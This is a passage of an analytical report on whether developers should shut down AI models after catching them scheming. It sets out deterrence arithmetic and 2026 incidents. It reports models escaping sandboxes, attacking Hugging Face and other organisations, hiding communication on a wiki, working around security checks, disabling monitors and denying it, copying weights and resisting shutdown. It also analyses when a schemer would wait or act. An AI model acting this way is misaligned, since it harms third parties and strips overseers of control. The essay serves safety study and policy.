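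The people deciding may also disagree about how likely scheming is. One who puts the chance at 40% and one who puts it at 1% are unlikely to agree about deployment, but they may be able to agree on what evidence would make them stop.

Redwood's other reasons are that the evidence would be valuable to governments and researchers. This argument for deployment is weaker if tests before release could produce the same evidence, and Redwood considers a catch before release the safest kind. But a model handles far more tasks after release and may be able to distinguish real work from a test, so some models might be caught only once they are in use.

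### The arithmetic of stopping at the first catch

Suppose a scheming model succeeds in 1% of its attempts and the developer catches the other 99%. If the developer changes nothing after each catch, a model that makes 100 attempts will probably succeed at least once, as Redwood Research calculates:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the developer stops using the model after the first catch, the model's chance of ever succeeding is only 1%, because it gets no second attempt if the first one fails.

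In practice, some attempts will fail without anyone noticing. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to making structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use, includes a formula for this. It considers a "one and done" policy, under which a developer that sees one clear and competent attempt at catastrophe withdraws all its AI systems until it has approval to resume. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that the developer catches it. An attempt that does neither leaves the model free to try again, so the chance that success comes before a catch is

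s / (s + c)

If s is 1% and c is 19%, this comes to 5%. The other 80% of attempts fail unnoticed. A developer that catches fewer than one attempt in five can therefore hold the total risk to 5%, however many times the model tries. The total risk depends on the ratio of c to s. If c drops to 4%, the risk rises to 20%, and if c drops to 1%, the risk rises to 50%.

The formula assumes that the chances are the same on every attempt. *Safety Cases* warns that a model could learn about the developer's defences from an unnoticed failure. If one such failure raised s from 1% to 5% for every later attempt, with c still at 19%, the total risk would be about 18% instead of 5%. *Safety Cases* suggests allowing for this by giving models some failed practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed.

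The strategy also assumes that the developer can respond between attempts. If 100 instances act at once, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is back to 63%. *Safety Cases* calls this a blitzkrieg. The paper also describes a "strike", in which AI systems that help to run hospitals or power grids threaten to disable them unless the developer helps the systems escape. Shutting down a model is much harder if people depend on it, so a developer needs a substitute ready before deploying the model in such places.

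Frequent attempts are risky for the model too. Redwood considers a model that makes more than 1,000 attempts during its deployment and cannot tell early tasks from late ones. If the developer carefully checks the first 0.25% of the work, there is a 92% chance that it includes an attempt, although reviewers might miss it. A model that makes only a few well-chosen attempts is much less likely to be caught this way.

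### When the threat itself deters

A model that understood this arithmetic might not try at all. *Safety Cases* gives a condition for a single attempt that is similar to the deterrence inequality but also counts what the model gets from behaving well. Combining this condition with the formula for repeated attempts gives a test of whether shutdown deters. This test is a new inference, not a published or tested result.

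Let G be what success is worth to the model, and let W be its continuation value, or what it stands to gain by behaving well. Shutdown counts as zero. A model that keeps trying until it succeeds or gets caught can expect G × s / (s + c), while one that never tries gets W. The model therefore attempts something only if

s / (s + c) > W / G

With the 5% chance from the earlier example, a model is deterred if W is 10% of G, but not if W is 2% of G. In the first case the developer needs to catch more than nine attempts for every one that would succeed, and in the second more than 49.

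The same test applies to the audit partner who was offered a $200,000 bribe. If exposure would cost the partner $3 million, then W is $3 million and G is $3.2 million, because G means everything the partner has after getting away with it. Honest work already gives the partner about 94% of what a successful fraud would (W / G), so a chance of exposure above 6.25% is enough, as before.

A scheming model may be far from that ratio. *Safety Cases* notes that some AI systems might want to change the world dramatically or control a large share of the universe's resources. Any reward a developer could safely offer would be worth little by comparison, so deterring such a system would require an impossibly high chance of capture.

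Developers might instead train a model to have goals that are easier to satisfy. *Safety Cases* describes a hypothetical model that cares only about its next score, which runs from 0 to 1. The developer gives it at least 0.9 if it isn't caught misbehaving and 0 if it is. Misconduct then benefits the model only if the chance of being caught is below 10%. It is hard to show that the model really cares about the score, because a schemer would also pursue high scores during training.

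Monitoring that is good enough to deter may still give poor protection against a model that tries anyway. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds this when it models countries that agree to restrain their AI development. A country has little reason to race ahead secretly once the chance of detection reaches about 32%, because cooperation is worth nearly as much to it as winning. But if it cheats anyway at that detection rate, it succeeds about 68% of the time. A developer that relied on deterrence alone would be taking the same gamble on its estimate of W.

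### A threat the model has to believe

A threat cannot deter a model that doesn't know about it or doesn't believe it. Models have good reason to be sceptical of what developers tell them. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes them as very vulnerable when judging what is true, because people have so much control over them. Developers test models in invented situations, and some researchers train models to believe falsehoods. A model that knows this might dismiss a shutdown policy as part of another test.

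People learn to take penalties seriously partly by seeing others receive them. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the attack on Hugging Face mathematically, points out that agents who watched others attack for days without consequences would lower their estimate of the risk. Its model leaves out this kind of learning, but the paper concludes that the possibility of detection loses its effect unless attackers are sometimes visibly caught.

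One difficulty with shutting a model down after its first catch is that the model cannot act on the lesson. Later models can learn of the case from their training data, but they will also learn of any case in which a developer caught a model and kept running it.

The model must also have something to lose from shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found some sign of this in all the models it tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Models disabled shutdown processes, pretended to share their developers' aims or copied weights elsewhere to protect themselves or another model. This suggests that shutdown can affect a model's choices, but the models resisted it rather than behaving better to avoid it.

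*Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes training that would remove this resistance. The training would reward a system for reasoning openly, helping with its own shutdown and supporting its successors, but not for preserving itself. If this worked completely, there would be little need for deterrence. But if training made a model indifferent to shutdown and left some other forbidden aim in place, the model would lose nothing by getting caught, so any chance of success would be worth taking.

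A developer therefore has to choose between a model that accepts shutdown and one that the threat of shutdown can deter. The second is more dangerous if the threat fails. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) argues that a highly capable AI with the wrong aims would almost always benefit at some point from removing the risk of shutdown, unless it preferred to be shut down. The threat would give such an AI a reason to attack the people making it.

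*Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether training might produce scheming models, is more cautious about this kind of argument. Most people could do more with a billion dollars, but few try to start a billion-dollar company, because trying is costly and would probably fail. A model with modest aims might make a similar choice. For example, a model that wants at least one paperclip, and can make a dozen today, has little reason to risk that for control of the world's metal.

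### Waiting for a better chance

The deterrence test compares trying now with never trying, but a model can also wait. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success today and expects a 30% chance in a year, with a 50% chance that the developer will still be using it then. Waiting is worth 15% of G, three times as much as trying now, not counting what the model gains in the meantime.

Waiting may even improve the model's odds. If a year without incident led the developer to relax its monitoring, so that c fell from 19% to 4%, the model's chance of success would rise from 5% to 20% with no change in its abilities. While the model waited, the developer would see only good behaviour and could not tell whether the model was honest, deterred or waiting for a better chance.

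Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional scheming model, CoCo-Q, that does most of an AI company's programming in March 2028. CoCo-Q finds several security flaws in its data centre, but no plan promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught, so it never tries to take over. It mostly does as it is told, though it quietly sabotages some safety research, and the company never learns that it is scheming. Its successor, CoCo-R, is more capable and also misaligned, and its deployment that December eventually leads to an AI takeover.

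In its work on known schemers, Redwood Research suggests another reason for a schemer to wait. Early discovery might make it much easier for the developer to find a training method that removes the behaviour, so the model might attempt an escape only rarely.

Not every model would be patient enough to wait. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a model that cares about collecting gold coins over the next six months but could not escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to plan for an escape. Short-term goals remove the benefit of waiting, but they also reduce W, since the model cares less about what it could gain by staying in use.

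### Models about to be replaced

The threat of shutdown weakens as a model approaches retirement, even if the monitoring and the policy stay the same, because the model has less to lose. Suppose a model would gain 10% of G from another year of use, at a steady rate. With 12 months left, W / G is 10%, so a 5% chance of success is not worth taking. With six months left, W / G is 5% and the model is indifferent. With one month left, W / G is below 1% and the same 5% chance is worth taking.

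Replacement also means that a model waiting for a better opportunity must act before it leaves service or give up on acting itself. Its last weeks in use may therefore be the most dangerous, and they come when its developer is busy with the next model.

The blackmail experiments described earlier, in which models faced replacement, fit this pattern. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* treats blackmail and espionage under threat of replacement as one stage in a broader progression from models protecting their own goals to models protecting one another. But researchers cannot tell how much the threat contributed from experiments that always include it. They would need to give the same model the same opportunity with different amounts of time left before replacement.

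A developer could offer the model something that would last after it is taken out of service. Redwood Research suggests offering an early scheming model a donation to a foundation that would look after its interests. In return, the model would stop sabotaging the company's work, reveal how it was dangerous or help make later models safe. Most of the money would probably stay invested until people had better tools to check that the model had kept its promise. The model could then decide how to spend it, provided the use was harmless.

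Such a payment could keep W above zero until the model's last day in use. The payment could be small if the model had little chance of success. Redwood is considering models with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, so by the deterrence test a payment worth slightly more than 1% of G would be enough. Some aims also take little money to satisfy. A model that cares about animal welfare might value a donation to that cause almost as much as gaining control.

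A weakness of the offer is that models may not trust the company to pay. AI systems are not legal persons and cannot sue if the company fails to pay, so Redwood wants independent trustees to hold the money. Redwood also expects that powerful models with unlimited ambitions would usually ignore the offer and try to take over.

### When a successor can finish the job

Being shut down may not matter much to a model if a later model will pursue the same aims. *Scheming AIs* illustrates this with imagined generations of OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-6 wants to create a particular data structure but cannot escape its developer's control, while GPT-8 will be able to escape. If GPT-8 will want the same thing, GPT-6 could help by hiding a security flaw in software that GPT-8 will later use. GPT-6 only has to expect that GPT-8 will create the data structure, even if it does not regard GPT-8 as itself.

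How likely that is depends on how training shapes a model's aims. *Scheming AIs* predicts that GPT-6's values will be much closer to GPT-8's than to any person's, because developers train both in similar ways, although differences in training could still make their values diverge. Redwood Research is more doubtful because many different goals might perform equally well in training, so two misaligned models could easily end up with different ones. A model that cares specifically about its own survival would also gain nothing from a successor's survival.

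Redwood considers two other ways a successor might help the earlier model. The successor could reward the earlier model for its assistance, but the two could not agree on this in advance, and the successor would be free to keep everything. The earlier model could also secretly shape its successor's training. But if the company had failed to give the earlier model the right aims, that model might do no better with its successor, particularly while hiding what it was doing.

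The models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* protected other models without being told to, but this may not reflect loyalty between generations. The researchers suggested several explanations to Fortune (2026), including a general reluctance to harm other agents and something like solidarity among AI systems. Neither requires shared long-term aims, so a model that protects another from harm might still not help it take over.

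Even if a model does count a successor's success as its own, this does not always make it bolder. Take a model that is about to leave service, with no continuation value of its own and a 5% chance of succeeding if it acts. Its successor has a 20% chance of achieving the same aims. If getting caught would leave the successor's chances unchanged, trying is worth

0.05 × G + 0.95 × 0.20 × G = 0.24G

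Doing nothing is worth 0.20G, which is less than trying is worth, so the model tries. But suppose the developer would respond to a catch by changing its training methods, which would cut the successor's chance to 5%. Trying is then worth 0.05 × G + 0.95 × 0.05 × G, or just under 0.10G, so the model does nothing.

The developer's use of the evidence can therefore deter a model that the shutdown itself would not deter. Unfortunately, a model that stays quiet also protects its successor, which is more dangerous.

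### What shutdown leaves in place

Shutting down a model stops its running instances, but the weights stay in storage. Keeping them lets investigators rerun the model, which METR could not do after the Hugging Face attack. *Safety Cases* also proposes keeping the weights and memory of AI advisers so that people can later judge the advice and reward the advisers for honesty.

But stored weights could be stolen, and a developer under commercial pressure could start using them again. Storing them may also weaken deterrence if the model expects someone to revive it. Suppose W is 10% of G, the chance of success is 5%, and the hope of revival makes shutdown worth 6% of G instead of zero. Trying is then worth 5% + 0.95 × 6%, or 10.7% of G, which exceeds W, so the threat of shutdown no longer deters the model. Deleting the weights would avoid this, but it would also destroy the best evidence about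 what went wrong.

Shutting a model down also leaves its earlier work in place. A scheming model that wrote code may have left security flaws in software the company still uses, and one that audited other models may have approved their faulty work. When the SEC barred BF Borgers from auditing public companies, other accountants had to review its clients' figures. A developer would likewise need to recheck everything important the model wrote or approved, without using that model.

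The training process that produced the model is harder to replace than the model itself. If the next model comes from similar data and methods, it may have the same aims, and it will start with a clean record. If every generation schemes and has a 5% chance of succeeding before it is first caught, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23% over five generations and 40% over ten. The real risk could be higher because later models will probably be more capable, or lower if the developer learns enough from the first catch to fix the problem.

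Redwood Research has since recommended a much broader response. It says that a company that finds strong evidence that a model in normal use is scheming should disclose it and stop almost all use of every model at least as capable. Redwood would apply this even to a new model that the company believes it has fixed, until independent experts agree that using it is the best way to reduce risk. The restriction would then carry over from one generation of models to the next, but it would cost a company far more than withdrawing one product. Redwood doubts that companies would act so responsibly.

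### Compared with striking off an auditor

Shutting a model down prevents further misconduct by every copy of it. But the developer may soon deploy a similar model, whereas an auditor who loses a licence cannot quickly train a replacement with the same character.

Striking off an auditor also warns other auditors. The closest equivalent to those auditors is a later model that reads about the case. It might be deterred if it had enough to lose and expected the same treatment, but if it had the same hidden aims, it might mainly learn how its predecessor got caught. Shutdown is more promising as an ordinary sanction on the developer rather than the model. Withdrawing a model costs the company revenue, so if it expects to withdraw any model that is caught, it has a reason to train the next one more carefully.

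The public learns about the danger from the disclosure of the catch, not from the shutdown. A company could publish everything and keep the model running, or withdraw the model quietly and call it an upgrade. A shutdown does make the disclosure more convincing, because a company is unlikely to give up a valuable product over evidence it does not believe.

The comparison is least certain for deterrence. A regulator can use fees and salaries to estimate what an auditor would lose, but a scheming model hides the aims that determine W and G. Developers can at least estimate s and c. *Safety Cases* describes how they could build realistic practice tasks, have models try their best to defeat the safeguards, and record how often the models succeed or get caught. Those tests can show roughly how much protection comes from stopping at the first catch, but not whether the threat of shutdown would prevent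 the first attempt.

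## What developers did after catching their models in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each found that its models had attacked other organisations' computers. Neither company adopted a general rule of full shutdown after one confirmed catch. They usually paused part of their work for days or weeks, repaired the safeguards that had failed and resumed. OpenAI did take two models out of use, apparently for good, but both were research models that no customer was using.

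### The model that kept trying

In May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods. Staff who used it under monitoring found that, unlike earlier models, it often kept trying when it met a restriction.

In one test, the developers told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the test's own instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published the results on GitHub. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and told its user it had done so.

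OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better on long tasks. The company also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that look harmless one by one can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

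OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating was lenient for one of the misses, a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out.

OpenAI restored limited access to the model several weeks before it published this account on 20 July. It said it had seen no serious evasion since restoring access, but did not say how long the pause had lasted.

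### Hugging Face, and a shutdown that took nine days

On the day that account came out, OpenAI's security staff found evidence of a much worse incident, in which other agents taking a hacking test had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) repeats METR's figures.

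Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and disclosed a security incident on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an internal alert about its agents' attack on its own systems. It discovered that they had also attacked Hugging Face only because staff investigating that alert found stolen Hugging Face credentials.

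OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and began shutting down the research model that had done most of the damage. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work with that family of models and locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down another saved version from the same family that was still in light use. OpenAI had to find the copies before it could stop them all, so a withdrawal that in principle takes effect at once took nine days from the discovery.

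The weights are now in restricted storage rather than deleted. OpenAI's report leaves open the possibility of re-enabling models for particular purposes under tighter controls.

The response also affected models that had not been involved. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards high-scoring attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on 18 August and said that the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company now also monitors far more of its research, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

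OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model in the attack, differently and kept it on sale. The model had played a smaller part, but its agents did run code on a Hugging Face server and copy private data into a public dataset. OpenAI points out that the agents in the original test lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. In another test, which OpenAI built after the attack, adding ChatGPT's surrounding software and instructions could cut its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is a good reason to think customers were safer than Hugging Face was, but it also means that the tendency remains when someone removes the safeguards, as OpenAI had done for the original test.

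### The warnings before the attack

The shutdown came after several earlier chances to stop. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the board and probing the internal network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

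On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service that carried the board. The next day, investigators found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service, and they took it offline. They closed the holes they knew of, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

The best argument from 2026 for the catch-once strategy is that OpenAI's research model could not have attacked anyone on 11 July if OpenAI had withdrawn it on 27 June or 5 July. OpenAI instead chose a repair that worked for about a day.

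The choice probably looked more reasonable at the time. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, and staff who stopped every run with odd network traffic would have stopped many runs. The people in charge of the July response also did not know what the message board meant, although colleagues had seen agents using it weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

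In calculations about stopping at the first catch, these warnings count as attempts that nobody caught. The chance of a catch depends on both the monitoring and whether the evidence reaches someone with the authority to act on it.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which did not cover these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company tuned its monitors with hindsight during its investigation, so the claim is little evidence of how well they would catch something new.

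### Anthropic's breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests that the company had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used internally. The tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest one about three months after it took place.

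Anthropic stopped some testing and training rather than the models themselves. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says it halted hacking tests run by outside parties and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. In November the company reported that it had tightened its rules for testing and suspended some of the tests that gave models internet access. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed a stage of pretraining, the first and longest phase of building a model, to improve security.

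The follow-up experiments described earlier suggest that both the models and the badly configured tests contributed to what happened. If so, fixing the tests alone would not be enough.

### Twelve minutes to notice, two and a half hours to stop

On 20 September a model that OpenAI was still training had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues, without access to the internet. Its searches turned up nothing useful, so it began testing the limits of its network access and reached a public chatbot. The model checked the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions.

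Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) sets out the timeline from OpenAI's incident report. The chatbot's first answer arrived at 9:50. OpenAI's monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. An automatic stop should have ended the run but failed, which left staff unsure whether they needed to end it themselves. Someone stopped the run by hand at 12:34.

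TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* also report the failed shutdown. All three accounts rely on OpenAI's own report, so they do not confirm one another. The admission is still believable, because the company had nothing to gain by inventing it.

Both the software and the staff failed. OpenAI had announced in August that staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In this case the 30 minutes ended at about 10:32, but the run continued for another two hours.

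OpenAI ended the run and said it would not resume training this model. It planned a new run with further improvements to alignment. On 25 September, it also announced a pause in training, testing and any tool use for its most capable models. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* links the pause to a different set of incidents that OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier, but the company's report ties it to 20 September.

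Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI says it fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul* quotes the company's figure of 11 days for the pause, which counts from the incident. Six of those days came after the public announcement.

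OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses in its internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed everything that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

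### A faster switch

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping models across its research computers. The software running a model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces output, and permission is denied if staff or a monitoring model has stopped the task. OpenAI says the model stops within 35 seconds of the decision, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

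The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the model, while most of the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September came before that decision, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Control Room would have helped in September mainly because a monitoring model can now order the stop itself.

The more important change may be that no model gets permission to run while Control Room is down. In September, the model kept running after the automatic stop failed. The new rule already covers research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest.

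As Infobae points out, an automatic stop will also interrupt legitimate work whenever the alarm is false. A stop that waits for a person is delayed until that person acts. Either kind has to happen quickly. At Hugging Face, agents went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

### The release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, in October. Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI called off the release in late September because the model had done worse in safety tests. In a document dated 18 November, OpenAI described the decision as a postponement to give it more time to meet its safety criteria.

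By then it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after news of the cancellation. Whether GPT-6.1 was retired or overtaken makes little practical difference, because customers never had it and a newer version soon replaced it.

This is the only one of the year's main incidents in which a developer lost a product launch because of safety problems. It is also the least like a catch, because OpenAI acted on poor test results and nobody has reported a deliberate act by the model that would prove hidden aims.

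### What outsiders found, and when

Outsiders were often the first to catch a model misbehaving. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts they had found on a German wiki for software developers. OpenAI's agents had been using the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company had stayed quiet about this for weeks. The day after the report was published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

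In June an OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. But the authorities did not hear about the incident until September, so for about three months the people responsible for those records did not know to check them.

Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no sign that its systems were affected. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unauthorised actions during one of its tests. OpenAI said in its account of the case that the agents had received no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet. The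 institute considers this a possible cause.

By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It did so as part of a review of past activity begun after the Hugging Face attack, so its live monitoring had probably missed many of these incidents or failed to alert the right people. Other AI companies disclosed their own incidents during the year.

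Delays like these weaken the catch-once strategy even if the developer responds perfectly once it knows. A model that does something forbidden in June and gets caught in September has had three months to try again.

### Five responses compared

The table covers the five cases in which a developer stopped a model, a release or part of its research.

| Case | Who noticed | What the developer stopped | For how long | What it published | What happened to the model |
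|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | OpenAI, during monitored internal use | Internal access to the model | Unknown; access returned some weeks before 20 July | Its own account, 20 July | Repaired and back in limited use |
| Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The research model; some training of other models | Model: no return announced. Training: two weeks, with the largest run held until 28 August | First notice 21 July, full report 26 August | Research model in quarantine; GPT-5.6 Sol still on sale |
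| Anthropic's test breaches | Disclosed by Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Disclosure 30 July, further post 31 August | No withdrawal announced |
| OpenAI's incident of 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring system | The training run, then work on its most capable models | Run: permanently. Other work: until 1 October | Incident report, 25 September | No further training; a fresh run planned |
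| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, in safety tests | The planned release | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | Brief mention, 18 November | Replaced by a newer version |

The September incident comes closest to catch-then-shut-down, because OpenAI caught the model, stopped it the same day and then abandoned it. The developer of the Hugging Face research model did much the same, but only after it did not act on several earlier warnings. The long-horizon model and Anthropic's breaches are clear cases of repair and resumption. GPT-6.1 Astra fits neither pattern well, because OpenAI withheld it from release without having caught it in the strict sense.

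That makes two shutdowns in five cases, or one if the strategy requires developers to act on the first clear evidence. The count also depends on what has to stay shut down. OpenAI's September pause was roughly as broad as Redwood Research recommends after strong evidence of scheming, even though nobody had shown that this model was scheming. But the pause lasted 11 days at most, and OpenAI itself chose when to end it. Every developer in the table kept building models of the same kind.

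Neither of the models that OpenAI shut down was earning money, so neither case shows whether a developer would switch off a product that customers were paying for. The closest case was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI kept selling.

### Proportionate responses or a time bomb?

One defence of the developers is that they had not caught a schemer. METR concluded that the Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, and OpenAI's own analysis points to a fairly ordinary cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents had no acceptable way to give up, so they kept looking for illegitimate ways to succeed.

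A developer can address cheating on impossible tasks without scrapping the model. Scrapping every model that cheated this way would be expensive, and the next one would probably face some impossible tasks too. OpenAI has started rewarding models in training for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely. It is also training them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

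Some observers found even the partial pauses encouraging. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and would have lost more researchers without a pause. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers could sanction the company by leaving, a penalty its models did not face.

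The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was more pessimistic about the long-horizon model in July. He praised OpenAI for pausing it and publishing a candid account. But he argued that if a model will get around its restrictions whenever it can, catching its attempts one by one cannot be the long-term answer, because later models will be better at evading restrictions. He considered catching them a useful extra layer of defence, but said a company that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". He compared the model to someone an employer would lock out permanently for repeatedly trying to get around the rules. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* similarly criticises the company's August report for treating the problem as mostly prosaic.

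Much of what happened next fits his prediction. OpenAI announced tighter security on 18 August, and a model got out again 33 days later. Training resumed on 1 October. On 3 and 6 October, agents working on internal programming tasks disabled or disrupted tools meant to detect misbehaviour, and one agent later denied it. According to tv3.lt's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną*, OpenAI said it had no convincing explanation yet and was still trying to establish whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or had some tendency to avoid oversight.

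The repairs did have some effect, though. The agents in July took control of another company's servers, whereas the model in September asked a chatbot some questions and set off an alarm within minutes. OpenAI rated the September incident far less serious. Better monitoring also detects more incidents, so a longer list does not prove that the models are getting worse.

Mowshowitz's argument about the cause is stronger. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the Hugging Face model, and that the training had then reinforced them. Closing a hole in the network doesn't address this, and neither does locking out the model if its replacement goes through the same training. Unlike his employer, who can hire someone else, OpenAI has to make the replacement itself.

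The evidence on whether changes to training are working is mixed. In Anthropic's repeated tests, newer Claude models behaved harmfully much less often than Mythos 5 had, but GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than expected in tests held after OpenAI had promised stronger alignment training. In November, staff at both companies told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control, and that the options under discussion included never releasing them. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had never been released outside OpenAI's research department.

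## What could bind a developer to act on a catch

A developer that withdraws a model after catching it misbehaving loses the income from it, while many of the people this protects are not its customers. The developer therefore gains from looking less closely, doubting the evidence and putting the model back into use early. But unlike a model, a company has money and a reputation to lose, and its leaders have careers to protect, so sanctions can change its decisions. In 2026 AI companies still made most of these decisions themselves, and most of the legal threats they faced applied only after someone had been harmed.

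### What a shutdown costs

Suppose shutting down a model would cost its developer $500 million, and keeping it running carries a 2% chance of a disaster that does $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the public is better off if the developer shuts the model down. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $100 million, and it does better to keep the model running. Shutting down costs the developer less only if it would have to pay for more than half of the damage.

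A penalty for using a model after a catch could cover the remaining $400 million. If F is the penalty and r is the chance that outsiders find out, r × F has to exceed $400 million. With a penalty of $2 billion, r must be above 20%. This is like the deterrence inequality for a human auditor, except that the developer controls most of the evidence and so can strongly influence r.

A rule that only punishes inaction after a catch gives developers a reason not to monitor their models. If better monitoring has a 10% chance of producing a catch, and every catch means a $500 million shutdown, the monitoring costs an expected $50 million beyond its own price. A sound rule would have to require monitoring as well, or make developers pay for harm they could have foreseen with better monitoring.

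A developer that stops can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI says its autumn pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing 11 days earlier, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The delay shows that a newly listed company can slow down voluntarily. It is weaker evidence that a company would act on a catch, because Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay.

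Employees can also put pressure on a developer by resigning and speaking out. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes how David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and said publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. A resignation like this can hurt a company's reputation and recruitment, but it leaves the next decision to the people who stayed.

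### Promises and internal rules

A company can promise in advance to stop, but it can also withdraw the promise. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and it needed no outside permission to do so.

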